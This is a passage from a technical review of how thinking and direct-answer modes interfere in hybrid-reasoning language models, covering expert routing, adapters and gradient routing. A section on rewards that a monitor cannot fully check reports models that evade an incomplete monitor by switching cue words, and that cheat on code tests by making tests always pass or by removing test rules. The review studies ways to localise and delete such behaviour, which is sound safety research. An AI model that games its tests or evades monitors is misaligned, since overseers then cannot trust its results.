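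They fed the original model answers it had already written in direct mode, while preventing some heads from attending to the empty block. Blocking the 5% of heads that attended to the block most moved Qwen3-8B's internal state 78% of the way to thinking mode, compared with 3% for a random 5% of heads. Most of the signal therefore passes through a small group of heads.

Reinforcement learning acted through some of the same heads. Replacing one head's output in the original model with its output in the trained model reproduced 44% of the shift at a later layer. That head was among the top 0.2% for attention to the empty block. The effects of different heads overlap, so their shares of the shift can't be added.

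*When Thinking Backfires* (2025), a study of how reasoning affects responses to harmful requests, also found many heads in Qwen3-4B that focus on the empty block when the model produces its first token in direct mode.

*Local Residual Controllers for Thinking-Mode Entry in Open Language Models*, an anonymous NeurIPS 2026 submission, compares attention with feed-forward networks. The researchers ran the same question in thinking and direct modes, then copied internal values from one run into the other at the last two positions of the prompt. They counted a copy as successful if the next-token probabilities became closer to those of the source mode. In Qwen3.5-4B, copying only the attention outputs succeeded every time by layer 16. Copying only the feed-forward outputs never switched the model from direct to thinking, and it worked at most 17% of the time in the other direction. In Nemotron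 Nano 4B, copying the attention outputs always succeeded, while copying the feed-forward outputs never did.

This evidence is preliminary because the models are small, some tests used only 12 prompts, and the main measure covers only the first token of the response. Zhu and colleagues found that the modes give that token very different probabilities (a KL divergence of 17–20) but differ by only 0.02–0.03 per token over the rest of the same text. Leakage develops in that later text, after a direct answer has begun correctly.

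These findings bear on Wang and colleagues' design, which duplicates the feed-forward networks and shares attention. Reinforcement learning could still change the shared heads, which might make the direct mode drift towards thinking even though a fixed rule selects the expert. Giving each mode its own copy of the few heads that read the marker would add far fewer weights than duplicating every feed-forward network. But this might not prevent the drift, because the heads that carry the signal may not do the reasoning, and none of these experiments located the parts of the network that do.

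## Experts and adapters: which parts to divide, and who chooses between them

A mixture-of-experts model already has several parallel feed-forward networks in each layer, so thinking and direct answering could settle into different experts without a fixed rule like the one in Path-Lock Expert, depending on how the model selects experts and what training rewards.

### How an ordinary router works

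Let x be the vector that reaches the experts at one token position. The router multiplies x by a matrix to get one score per expert, then turns the scores into probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1. Only the k experts with the highest probabilities run, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs:

output = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token. The router chooses again at every token and in every such layer. Two tokens from the same sentence can therefore pass through different experts, as the Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts* points out.

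Without further pressure, a router may rely on a few experts and neglect the rest. Developers usually prevent this with a balancing loss,

n Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ,

where n is the number of routed experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. If each token uses one expert, the loss is 1 when the load is perfectly even and n when one expert does everything.

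This loss depends on how much work each expert does, not what kind, so it can discourage separation by mode. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that thinking answers have 5,000 tokens and direct answers 500, so thinking makes up ten elevenths of the tokens. If a layer has two experts and the router firmly assigns one to each mode, the balancing loss is 2[(10/11)² + (1/11)²] = 1.67. Splitting both modes evenly between the experts lowers it to 1.

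### What experts specialise in

Since the router's scores are a linear function of x, it sends tokens with similar vectors to similar sets of experts. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue that specialisation therefore comes from how the model represents its input, not from the routing design. Thinking and direct answers have different average vectors, which is how Liu and Honavar found their leakage direction. But the router also responds to everything else in the vector, including which word the token is.

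In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model, tested whether its experts specialise by subject. They used the Pile, a collection of text with labelled sources such as ArXiv, GitHub and PubMed, and measured how much of each expert's work came from each source. They found little systematic difference and concluded that routing follows syntax more than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes a repeat of the test on a newer model, which also found little variation. It suggests that such a test could miss real specialisation, because an expert may handle many narrow, unrelated topics spread fairly evenly across the sources.

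Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, compared the most-used experts across nine subject areas in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the hybrid-thinking model Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each pair of areas, they divided the number of shared experts by the number used by at least one of the two, and the average was about 0.87 in all three models. In a model that uses eight experts at a time, two areas that share seven of them score only 7/9, or 0.78, so an average of 0.87 means that most areas used nearly the same experts. The figure may be too high, because the researchers normally recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words whatever the subject.

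All these comparisons are between subjects. They suggest that an ordinary router is unlikely to separate modes neatly, but a direct test would give a model the same questions in both modes and compare the experts it used.

### The same architecture with separable experts

How often an expert runs doesn't show whether the model depends on it. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tested this by removing experts. They trained two models with the same architecture, each with 128 experts per layer, on the same trillion tokens. One was a standard mixture-of-experts model. The other, EMO, was trained with an added rule that every token in a document had to use experts from a shared pool. To select each document's pool, the software averaged the router's probabilities over all the tokens and picked high-scoring experts.

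The balancing loss could have undone this by pushing each document's tokens towards many experts. The researchers avoided the problem by balancing the load over many documents at once. They also varied the pool's size at random so that the model would work with different numbers of experts.

When only the quarter of the experts most relevant to each subject were kept, the standard model lost more than 10 percentage points on a broad set of exam subjects, while EMO lost about 1. With an eighth, the standard model lost about 15 points and EMO about 3. With all the experts in place, the two models scored similarly, although EMO was slightly worse on some tests, such as grade-school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%).

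When the researchers grouped tokens by their routing, the standard model's groups included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's groups included health, news reporting and American politics. Both models had the same number and arrangement of weights, so the difference came from the training rule. Dividing a layer into experts makes separation possible, but training determines whether it happens and what gets separated.

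EMO's rule wouldn't necessarily separate thinking from direct answering. The tokens in a document usually share a subject, and so do a long and a short answer to the same algebra question, so the two answers might use mostly the same experts. To separate the modes, developers would have to make the pool of experts depend on the mode.

### Metis-HOME: a router that chooses the mode

In *Metis-HOME*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Meituan assigned one expert to thinking and another to non-thinking. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a dense model that takes images and text, and duplicated the feed-forward network in every layer to make the two experts, which share attention. A small trained router chooses between them for each question. In the main text of *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang and colleagues describe this router as choosing for each token, but Lan and colleagues describe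 one choice per question.

Before the model had separate experts, the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 reasoning problems with images, rewarding correct answers in the required format. They then copied the feed-forward networks and fine-tuned the divided model on 8,000 thinking examples and 8,000 non-thinking ones. The thinking examples were mostly problems that the model got right in only some of eight attempts, with its own correct solutions as targets. If it failed every time, a stronger model supplied the solution. The non-thinking examples covered general questions about images, reading text in images, and captions. The total loss was the usual loss on the answer plus a loss for choosing the wrong expert.

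The table shows average scores on six reasoning benchmarks and eight general ones. It also lists one of the eight general benchmarks separately: OCRBench, which tests reading text in images.

| Model | Reasoning | General | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2 | 70.3 | 88.4 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 44.0 | 67.2 | 61.5 |
| Metis-HOME | 46.1 | 71.2 | 87.0 |
| Metis-HOME without the reinforcement learning start | 45.4 | 70.8 | 85.9 |

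Lan and colleagues conclude that their design resolves the trade-off between reasoning and general ability, but they don't report a dense model fine-tuned on the same 16,000 examples. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone had no such examples of reading text or describing images, and practice at those tasks could have restored its scores without separate parameters. The last row doesn't provide the missing comparison because it changes only the starting weights, though it does show that starting from the reinforcement learning weights contributed little to the final scores.

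The gain in the general average depends on one of the eight benchmarks, MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning with images and also counts towards the reasoning average. The MathVista score rose from 66.8 to 76.0, but without it the general average fell slightly, from 70.8 for the original model to 70.5 for Metis-HOME. That is still far better than the 66.0 after reinforcement learning alone, so the second stage restored most of the lost general ability.

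Metis-HOME reasoned in roughly 78–98% of cases on four of the reasoning benchmarks and in about 2–5% on three general ones. On MMMU, which covers many university subjects, it reasoned on 0% of American literature questions and 100% of calculus questions. The router may not fully explain these differences, because the shared attention layers also received the fine-tuning prompt, which instructed the model to reason about mathematical and logical questions and leave the reasoning block empty for general ones.

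It is also unclear whether these percentages measure the router's choices. Lan and colleagues define them as the share of questions sent to the thinking expert, but two details suggest that they count responses that contain reasoning. The first is the starting value of 100%. An untrained router would be unlikely to send every question to the same expert, whereas two identical copies of a reasoning model would both write out reasoning. The second is the sharp fall that followed, which Lan and colleagues attribute to the model learning to close the reasoning block as soon as it opened. KRAFTON changed its tags to avoid the same problem.

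### Wrong choices and missing instructions

None of the percentages is an error rate, since some of the mathematics problems that Metis-HOME answered directly may not have needed reasoning. Running both experts on every question would give a better measure. The router lowers accuracy when the expert it selects gets a question wrong that the other gets right, and it wastes computation when it sends a question to the thinking expert that the direct expert also gets right.

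Suppose the thinking expert solves 80% of a set of hard problems and the direct expert solves 30%. If the router sends a representative tenth of them to the direct expert, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75%. Improving the thinking expert would raise that figure, but the system would still score lower than the thinking expert alone unless the direct expert became equally good.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, report a case with a much larger loss. They used a language model to classify each question and send it to one of several specialists. The mathematics specialist scored 50.4 on mathematics by itself. The full system scored 41.5 with one language model as the classifier and 21.5 with another. The specialists were the same both times, so the classifier's choices caused the difference. Routers inside a model can make similar errors. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026)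 attributes some reasoning failures to such errors in models that handle images. The model reads the image correctly, but the visual input leads the router to choose experts poorly suited to the reasoning. The paper proposes giving the relevant experts more weight.

A fixed rule selects an expert without assessing the question, but someone has to state the mode. If a prompt has no marker, Path-Lock Expert either reports an error or uses a default expert, depending on its settings. The rule searches only the prompt, so the model can't switch experts by writing a marker in its response. It also avoids matching similar strings, such as a longer word that begins with "think". But it treats a marker the same way whether the user is giving an instruction or only mentioning the marker. If a user selects direct answering and then asks what /think means, the rule selects the thinking expert because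 /think is the last marker in the prompt.

A fixed rule also follows the user's choice when that choice is poor. A user who selects direct answering for an olympiad problem gets the direct expert, whereas a learned router might have detected the difficulty. A developer can combine the two approaches by having a classifier propose a mode and write it into the prompt as a marker, which the fixed rule then uses to select the expert. The classifier could still be wrong, but the user could see its choice and change it.

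Path-Lock Expert uses one expert for the whole text, including earlier messages. If the mode changes partway through a conversation, the software has to process those messages again, as it would with two separate models.

### DEMix: separate experts against a label

DEMix, an earlier design, uses a fixed rule to choose between experts, and its tests include a control that Metis-HOME lacks. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on eight kinds of text, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and product reviews. Each layer had one feed-forward expert for each kind, and a document's source determined which expert processed it. All eight kinds shared the same attention parameters.

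The researchers also trained a dense model on equal amounts of each kind of text, with a token at the start of each text block marking its source. That token has the same function as a mode marker. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sizes are those of the dense models. When DEMix runs one expert, it uses about as many weights for each token as the corresponding dense model, but it stores more.

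| Model | 125 million | 350 million | 760 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, with a source token | 19.2 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| DEMix, one expert chosen by source | 18.4 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| DEMix, weighted mixture of experts | 17.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 13.4 |

At the smallest size, separate experts clearly did better than a token. At the largest, the dense model beat DEMix with one expert and matched the mixture. We would expect this if sharing causes interference mainly in small models. But the largest experts may also have had too little training, because every model trained for about 48 hours and each DEMix expert saw only one kind of text.

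Some kinds of text also benefited from sharing. At the largest size, giving product reviews their own expert lowered perplexity from 14.0 to 12.6 compared with an ordinary dense model, but perplexity on Reddit comments rose from 28.4 to 30.6. It also rose on news articles and general web text. These sources overlap with others, so their experts lost useful examples when the data was divided. Thinking and direct answers to mathematics problems also overlap, partly because they use the same mathematics.

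### What remains after removing an expert

Each DEMix expert handles one source, so a developer can delete the expert for a given source. Gururangan and colleagues did this with their smallest model and compared the result with a model retrained without that source. Perplexity on the source averaged 18.2 with its expert, 28.5 without it, and 30.6 after retraining. Deleting the expert therefore removed about five sixths of the benefit of training on that source.

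The remaining sixth may be knowledge in the shared weights. For one collection of news sentences, perplexity was 25.5 after deletion and 30.4 after retraining, which suggests that other parts of the model had learned something from those sentences. But for general web text and a second news collection, the model with the deleted expert did worse. The retrained model was also trained on old books in place of the missing source, so the two models differed in more than one way. Average perplexity is also weak evidence of whether a model remembers a particular passage. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deletion doesn't guarantee forgetting, because every source changes the attention and input weights.

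FlexOlmo addresses this weakness by freezing the shared weights. Shi and colleagues began with a dense model of seven billion parameters, trained on public text. For each additional dataset, they placed a copy of the feed-forward networks beside the originals and trained it on the new data, keeping the originals and attention frozen. Each copy therefore learned to work with the same public model, without access to anyone else's data. Each also had its own routing vector, whose product with x gives the expert's score. To combine the experts, they put them side by side and stacked the routing vectors into one router. The largest version has eight experts, including the public one, and uses four for each token.

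Removing an expert and its routing vector takes away all the weights that its dataset changed. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. But the original public model, which had no news expert, had already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model. Much of the ability to write news therefore comes from other text, and removing the expert doesn't take it away.

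This removal is slightly less clean if the developers fine-tune all the routing vectors together after combining the experts, using public documents chosen to resemble each private dataset. This step improved the average score of a four-expert version from 46.7 to 47.8, but it lets one dataset indirectly influence the routing of the others. Removing a dataset strictly would mean undoing that step or repeating it without the dataset.

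An expert can still reveal its training data while the expert is in use. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document, and checked whether any of ten continuations closely matched the original. A dense model trained on the dataset reproduced 1.6% of the documents, FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7%, and the public model, which had not been trained on the documents, reproduced 0.1%.

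Training the experts separately also had a drawback. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, against 47.8 for FlexOlmo, though it used about twice as much computing power. With the same computing power as FlexOlmo and half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3. Joint training thus made good use of the extra computation, and sharing weights did not prevent the model from learning all the subjects.

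Freezing could also reduce interference between modes. Path-Lock Expert trains its attention layers on both thinking and direct answers, so the modes can still interfere there. If a developer froze the attention layers and trained only the two experts, thinking examples could no longer change any weight used in direct mode. Any tendency to deliberate already present in the frozen layers would remain, though, and the direct expert would have to counteract it.

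### Which layers to divide

Metis-HOME, DEMix, FlexOlmo and Path-Lock Expert all divide the feed-forward networks in every layer. Lan and colleagues give two reasons for sharing attention: most mixture-of-experts models do so, and both modes need attention to relate the parts of a text to one another. In preliminary experiments, Gururangan and colleagues alternated divided layers with shared ones. This gave worse results, especially for the most distinctive kinds of text, and they suspect the shared layers acted as a bottleneck.

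EMO's routing differed more between subjects in later layers than in early ones, so dividing only the later layers might be enough for some purposes and would save memory. But none of these studies compared different choices of which layers to divide between thinking and direct answering. The steering and patching experiments showed that the attention heads that read the mode marker are another candidate for division, and all four designs leave them shared.

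### Adapters

Low-rank adapters, the small corrections to frozen weight matrices described earlier, give each mode some weights of its own while adding the fewest parameters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction for each of the two modes adds about 1.6% to the parameter count in total, compared with 100% for a second copy of the matrix. Wang and colleagues, who built Path-Lock Expert, suspect that such adapters are too small to separate the modes, but they didn't test this.

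In one respect, adapters separate the modes more completely than Path-Lock Expert does. If all the original weights are frozen and each mode has its own adapter, training one mode can't change any parameters the other uses. It is uncertain whether an adapter's small correction can change the original model's behaviour enough, and this may depend on what the model has already learned.

Some steering results suggest that a small change can be enough to alter how a model generates. Liu and Honavar made Qwen3-8B far more accurate in direct mode by adding a multiple of one fixed vector at one layer. That vector has fewer numbers than a rank-one correction to a single weight matrix. But it only brought out Qwen3-8B's existing ability to reason at length. Suppressing deliberation while keeping answers accurate may take a larger change, and teaching a model to reason for the first time probably would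 too.

Cao and colleagues trained one adapter on both thinking and direct answers, so their experiment doesn't test separation. A suitable experiment would use the same starting checkpoint and examples throughout. It would compare two rank-16 adapters, one for each mode, with a single rank-32 adapter for both, which has the same total number of parameters. Full fine-tuning of the dense model would show how much the adapters lose by being small. If the two separate adapters leaked less than the single one, separation would be helping. If they leaked equally but full fine-tuning did better, the limit would be the size of the adapters.

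## Gradient routing: training that assigns behaviours to chosen parameters

Gradient routing lets the developer choose which weights each training example may change. All the weights can still help to produce an output, whereas with separate experts a direct answer never passes through the thinking expert. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method as a way to confine an ability to a known part of a network, so that the developer can later delete that part.

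### How the mask works

The developer labels some of the training data, for example as text about viruses, and reserves a region of the network for it. A mask m then sets how far each kind of example may change each weight. In the simplest form, the gradient step becomes

θ ← θ − η m ⊙ ∇L(θ),

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. An entry of 1 allows the usual change and an entry of 0 prevents it. For labelled examples, m is 1 in the reserved region and 0 elsewhere. After training, the developer sets the region's weights to zero, and the model loses whatever it could do only with their help.

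Cloud and colleagues apply the mask at an earlier point, during backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients by working backwards from the loss. For a unit v that feeds into several units u, backpropagation normally computes

∂L/∂v = Σ_u (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂v).

Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α that depends on the example. When α = 0, no learning signal passes back along that connection. The forward calculation, which produces the output, stays the same.

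A protected weight can therefore contribute to the output on an example without changing, whereas an expert reserved for another mode doesn't run at all. This difference matters when some labels are missing.

### A worked example

Suppose a model calculates

output = a + (r + f)s,

where s is 1 for text on a special topic and 0 for ordinary text. The target is 1 for ordinary text and 2 for special text. The weights a and r are general, f is the reserved region, and all three start at zero.

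Ordinary training ends at a = 1 and r = f = ½, because r and f always receive the same gradient. Deleting f then removes only half of the special behaviour. If special examples are allowed to change only f, training ends at a = 1, r = 0 and f = 1. Deleting f then lowers the output for special text from 2 to 1 and leaves the output for ordinary text unchanged.

If the developer has labelled only half of the special examples, and unlabelled examples can change every weight, then all the special examples move f but only the unlabelled half move r. Training ends at r = ⅓ and f = ⅔, so deleting f removes two thirds of the behaviour.

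Data filtering, which discards the labelled examples, does worse here because the model still trains on the unlabelled half, and with enough training r reaches 1. Separate experts have the same problem, because if labelled examples run only through f and unlabelled ones only through the general weights, r has to learn the whole behaviour by itself.

| Training | Special behaviour left without f, all examples labelled | Special behaviour left without f, half labelled |
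|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 50% |
| Data filtering | 0% | 100% |
| Separate experts | 0% | 100% |
| Gradient routing | 0% | 33% |

Routing works even better if the model trains on the ordinary and labelled examples first. By the time it reaches the unlabelled ones, f is already 1, so they produce no error and r stays at 0.

### Digits, stories and a gridworld

Cloud and colleagues first tested the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from the list. The images were handwritten digits, and the list had 32 numbers. Training on digits 0–4 could affect only one half of the list, and training on digits 5–9 only the other half. A penalty kept the numbers small.

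To check the separation, the researchers trained extra decoders that each took one half as input. The decoder for the 5–9 half reconstructed those digits but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't arise by default, since an autoencoder trained on only one of the two sets can reconstruct the other well.

The next experiment removed the topic of forests from a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. A fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland. The researchers added new neurons to some layers and lowered the learning rate of the original neurons on selected words in the forest stories. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

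When some of the forest stories had no label, this method removed more of the topic than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. Deleting a DEMix-style expert removed nothing unless every forest story had a label, as expected from the worked example. When they were all labelled, filtering was the most robust to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of routed data.

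A test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters gave a less clear result. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of virology by routing only 20 tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage wasn't selective. They then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general text and for 20 steps on two of the biology texts. The biology loss stayed 0.18 above its original level and the general loss 0.03 above. Training repeatedly on two texts is a weak attempt at relearning, which could account for part of the difference.

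The third application was a reinforcement learning agent that moved around a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The developer wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but could see which of the two it had reached only in some episodes. The agent could tell which squares the developer could see. Its network had two experts and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the developer could see which one the agent had reached, only the matching expert learned from the episode, and the gate learned to select that expert. In all other episodes, the whole network learned.

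After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert. With 5% of squares visible to the developer, this agent did about as well as the comparison methods did with six times as many visible squares. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid the ghost when the developer could see it and to seek it out when the developer could not.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues attribute the results with missing labels to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples creates features in the reserved region that are also useful for related, unlabelled examples. The network uses the region on those examples too, which lowers their error, so the rest of the network learns less from them.

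In another of their experiments, absorption went beyond the labelled word. They trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the single token "California" to one entry of the model's internal vectors. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that entry also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested absorption more directly with selective gradient masking, which masks the gradients of the weights themselves. The earlier method disturbed the gradients of weights that were meant to keep learning, and it left part of each feed-forward network unprotected. The new method sorts the training data into three groups. Examples confidently labelled as unwanted update only the reserved weights. For examples confidently labelled as wanted, the reserved weights are set to zero, which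 teaches the rest of the model to work without them. All other examples train the whole model normally.

The researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units for Spanish, then deleted these to try to remove the language. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the resulting model was almost as bad at Spanish as one trained on no Spanish. It also lost some English, and its English was about as good as that of a model trained on filtered data 80% of the way through training.

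To measure how much Spanish got past the mask, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, the masked model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leakage of 0.7%, whereas filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

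Shilov and colleagues also examined the gradients of a model trained with perfect labels but without masks. Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than in the general ones. But the general weights responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English, which would suggest more leakage than the losses show. They suspect that the direction of the gradients also matters. The worked example gives another reason not to rely on the size of the gradients. An unlabelled special example changes r and f equally, and r stays small only because f has already reduced the error.

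### Wrong labels and relearning

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test on English Wikipedia, using a model with 254 million parameters and labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The unwanted topic was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared masking against two filters, a weak one that dropped the biology articles and a strict one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

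At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its final performance on the neighbouring subjects was between those of the two filtered models. Articles with other labels probably still contained biology, and masking seems to have kept some of it out of the general weights without discarding the articles. Masking reduced general performance by as much as losing about 5% of the training computation would.

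The researchers then retrained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representation of unwanted material.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
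| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Unlearning doesn't require training a new model, but it was by far the easiest method to undo. Masking was about as hard to undo as filtering. It was slightly harder to undo than the weak filter, partly because its general performance was worse. It had no advantage in the later stages of retraining over a weakly filtered model that was stopped early to match that performance.

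### Several versions from one training run

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used routing to build one model that a company could offer in several versions. For example, a vetted laboratory might get the version with virology knowledge, while other customers get one without it.

Each feed-forward layer has a large core and a small module for each sensitive subject. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from this text, but in the main experiment the core learned from only half of the virology batches. Training the core on more of them improves the model's performance on virology, but the model also keeps more virology knowledge after the developer removes the module. The other modules don't run on virology text, so this design also divides part of the forward calculation by subject. Unlike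 DEMix, it has a feed-forward core that runs on every kind of text.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues scored each model by how far through training an ordinary model reached the same loss. If the ordinary model reached it 60% of the way through, the compute ratio is 0.60. Lower ratios are better for removed subjects, but even perfect filtering doesn't bring the ratio to zero, because general text also helps a model predict technical text.

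With full labels, the single routed model closely matched five separately filtered models while using a fifth of the training computation. Low-rank adapters added to a model trained only on general text did equally well. Gradient routing therefore had no clear advantage over training separate adapters when the labels were good.

When half of the data had no labels, the average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. The routed modules also worked well together, whereas switching on all the adapters at once made the model worse at every subject. Four modules give 16 possible versions of the model, and filtering would need a separate training run for each.

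### Rewards that a monitor can't fully check

A penalty on words such as "wait" could teach a model to deliberate without them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same problem in a small model that answers questions such as what colour a banana is. The reward included an unintended bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed". An automatic monitor detected "actually" but missed "indeed", and penalising the flagged answers made the model switch to "indeed".

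Their alternative adds two adapters of equal size to a frozen model and deletes one of them after training. Training on flagged answers updates only this disposable adapter, at double strength, while training on all other answers updates both. Flagged answers keep their reward, so the model gains nothing extra by evading the monitor. The researchers also train the model with the disposable adapter switched off, usually on a separate task, so that it works after the deletion.

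One experiment trained Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle in which the model submitted both its solution and the code that tested it. The monitor recognised only one way of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passed. When training penalised flagged answers, the model stopped doing this but removed a rule from the test in about 26% of its answers. With routing, it cheated in the detectable way in up to 38% of answers before the chosen parameters were deleted, and almost never cheated afterwards. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's in a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible.

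Ward and colleagues included a control with the same number of added parameters, which the published tests of Path-Lock Expert lack. A model with the same two adapters but no routing still cheated in about 22% of answers after they deleted one adapter. The improvement therefore came from the rule about which answers could change the added parameters, not from the parameters alone.

This result doesn't demonstrate absorption, because there was little undetected cheating to absorb. The detectable cheat already earned the full reward, so the model rarely tried the others. In some of the smaller tasks, undetected cheating did continue throughout training, and deletion still reduced it. Ward and colleagues propose two explanations. The disposable adapter may already make cheating likely, so that an undetected cheat produces a smaller update overall, or the adapter may take a larger share of each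 update. Only the first happens in the worked example. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for the second as weak, because the gradients in their exploratory tests didn't separate as clearly as in Shilov and colleagues' model.

The paper's largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. When a prompt asked for cheating on 99 new tasks, the routed model never cheated. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a model with the same adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%. Each method had a single training run. When the prompt didn't ask for cheating, most of the models cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, too few to compare the methods.

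### What deletion can control

Fine-tuning a fully shared network can suppress a behaviour while leaving most of the weights that produce it in place, which is probably why RMU was so easy to reverse. Deleting weights comes closer to removing the behaviour, provided the behaviour depends on them, because a prompt can't reactivate deleted weights.

Deleting the chosen parameters may not remove an ability. The ability survives in the rest of the network if the labels miss too much of the relevant text, or if general text also teaches it. A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering.

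Deletion can also remove too much. In Ward and colleagues' method, honest answers train both adapters, so some skill at the intended task may end up in the one that is later deleted. Their method often did worse on that task than a reward penalty. Cloud and colleagues note that when a wanted and an unwanted ability depend on the same knowledge, removing the unwanted one may necessarily harm the other.

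This overlap would matter for hybrid-thinking models. A developer could route thinking examples to a region, keep it on for thinking and switch it off for direct answers. Labelling would be easy because each training example comes with its mode. But both modes need the same mathematics, and some of it could end up in the region that is switched off for direct answers. None of these four groups tested this.

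As with EMO, the training rule creates the separation, so it is hard to treat architecture and training as alternatives. Shilov and colleagues used a standard transformer whose design didn't distinguish the reserved attention head from the other 31. Ward and colleagues' control had separate parameters, but ordinary training didn't confine the behaviour to them.

### Doubts about scale

The largest models trained with gradient routing had 5 billion parameters for pretraining, 8 billion for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, and their evidence that leakage falls as models grow only covers models of up to 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues found that removal became more effective as models grew to 5 billion parameters, but they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

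That improvement is also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues found that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters for misuse. They also gave every model the same number of tokens, about half a million, to relearn each removed subject. This is a smaller fraction of a large model's training, so it makes large models look more resistant to relearning. They don't know whether the separation would survive instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models.

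Filtering may also need less accurate labels than its critics assume. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data token by token instead of discarding whole documents. One of their methods keeps the medical tokens as context but prevents any weights from learning from them, which amounts to gradient routing without a reserved region. Another replaces the tokens with a placeholder. With the placeholder, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

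Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew beyond 61 million parameters. Label errors made filtering less effective, but Rathi and Radford could compensate by removing more text, given enough training compute. If that holds for larger models, a developer who needs only one restricted model may prefer filtering because it is simpler. Routing would still have an advantage when labels miss much of the unwanted material or when a company wants several versions of a model from one training run.

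The size of that advantage depends on which examples the labels miss. Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, so the labelled virology texts resembled the unlabelled ones. A real classifier might miss an entire branch of virology, and features learned from the other branches might not absorb it. Ward and colleagues' monitor for Qwen3-8B systematically missed certain cheats, but the model used them too rarely to test absorption in a model of that size.

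## Multilingual and multi-task models: interference measured with controls

Researchers were measuring interference between languages years before hybrid-thinking models existed. When a model of fixed size learns more languages, it often gets worse at the ones it already had, a problem known as the curse of multilinguality. The proposed causes are much the same as for leakage: conflicting gradients, too few weights and badly balanced data. But the multilingual tests were better controlled, because many included a model trained on one language alone and changed one factor at a time.

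### English and one other language

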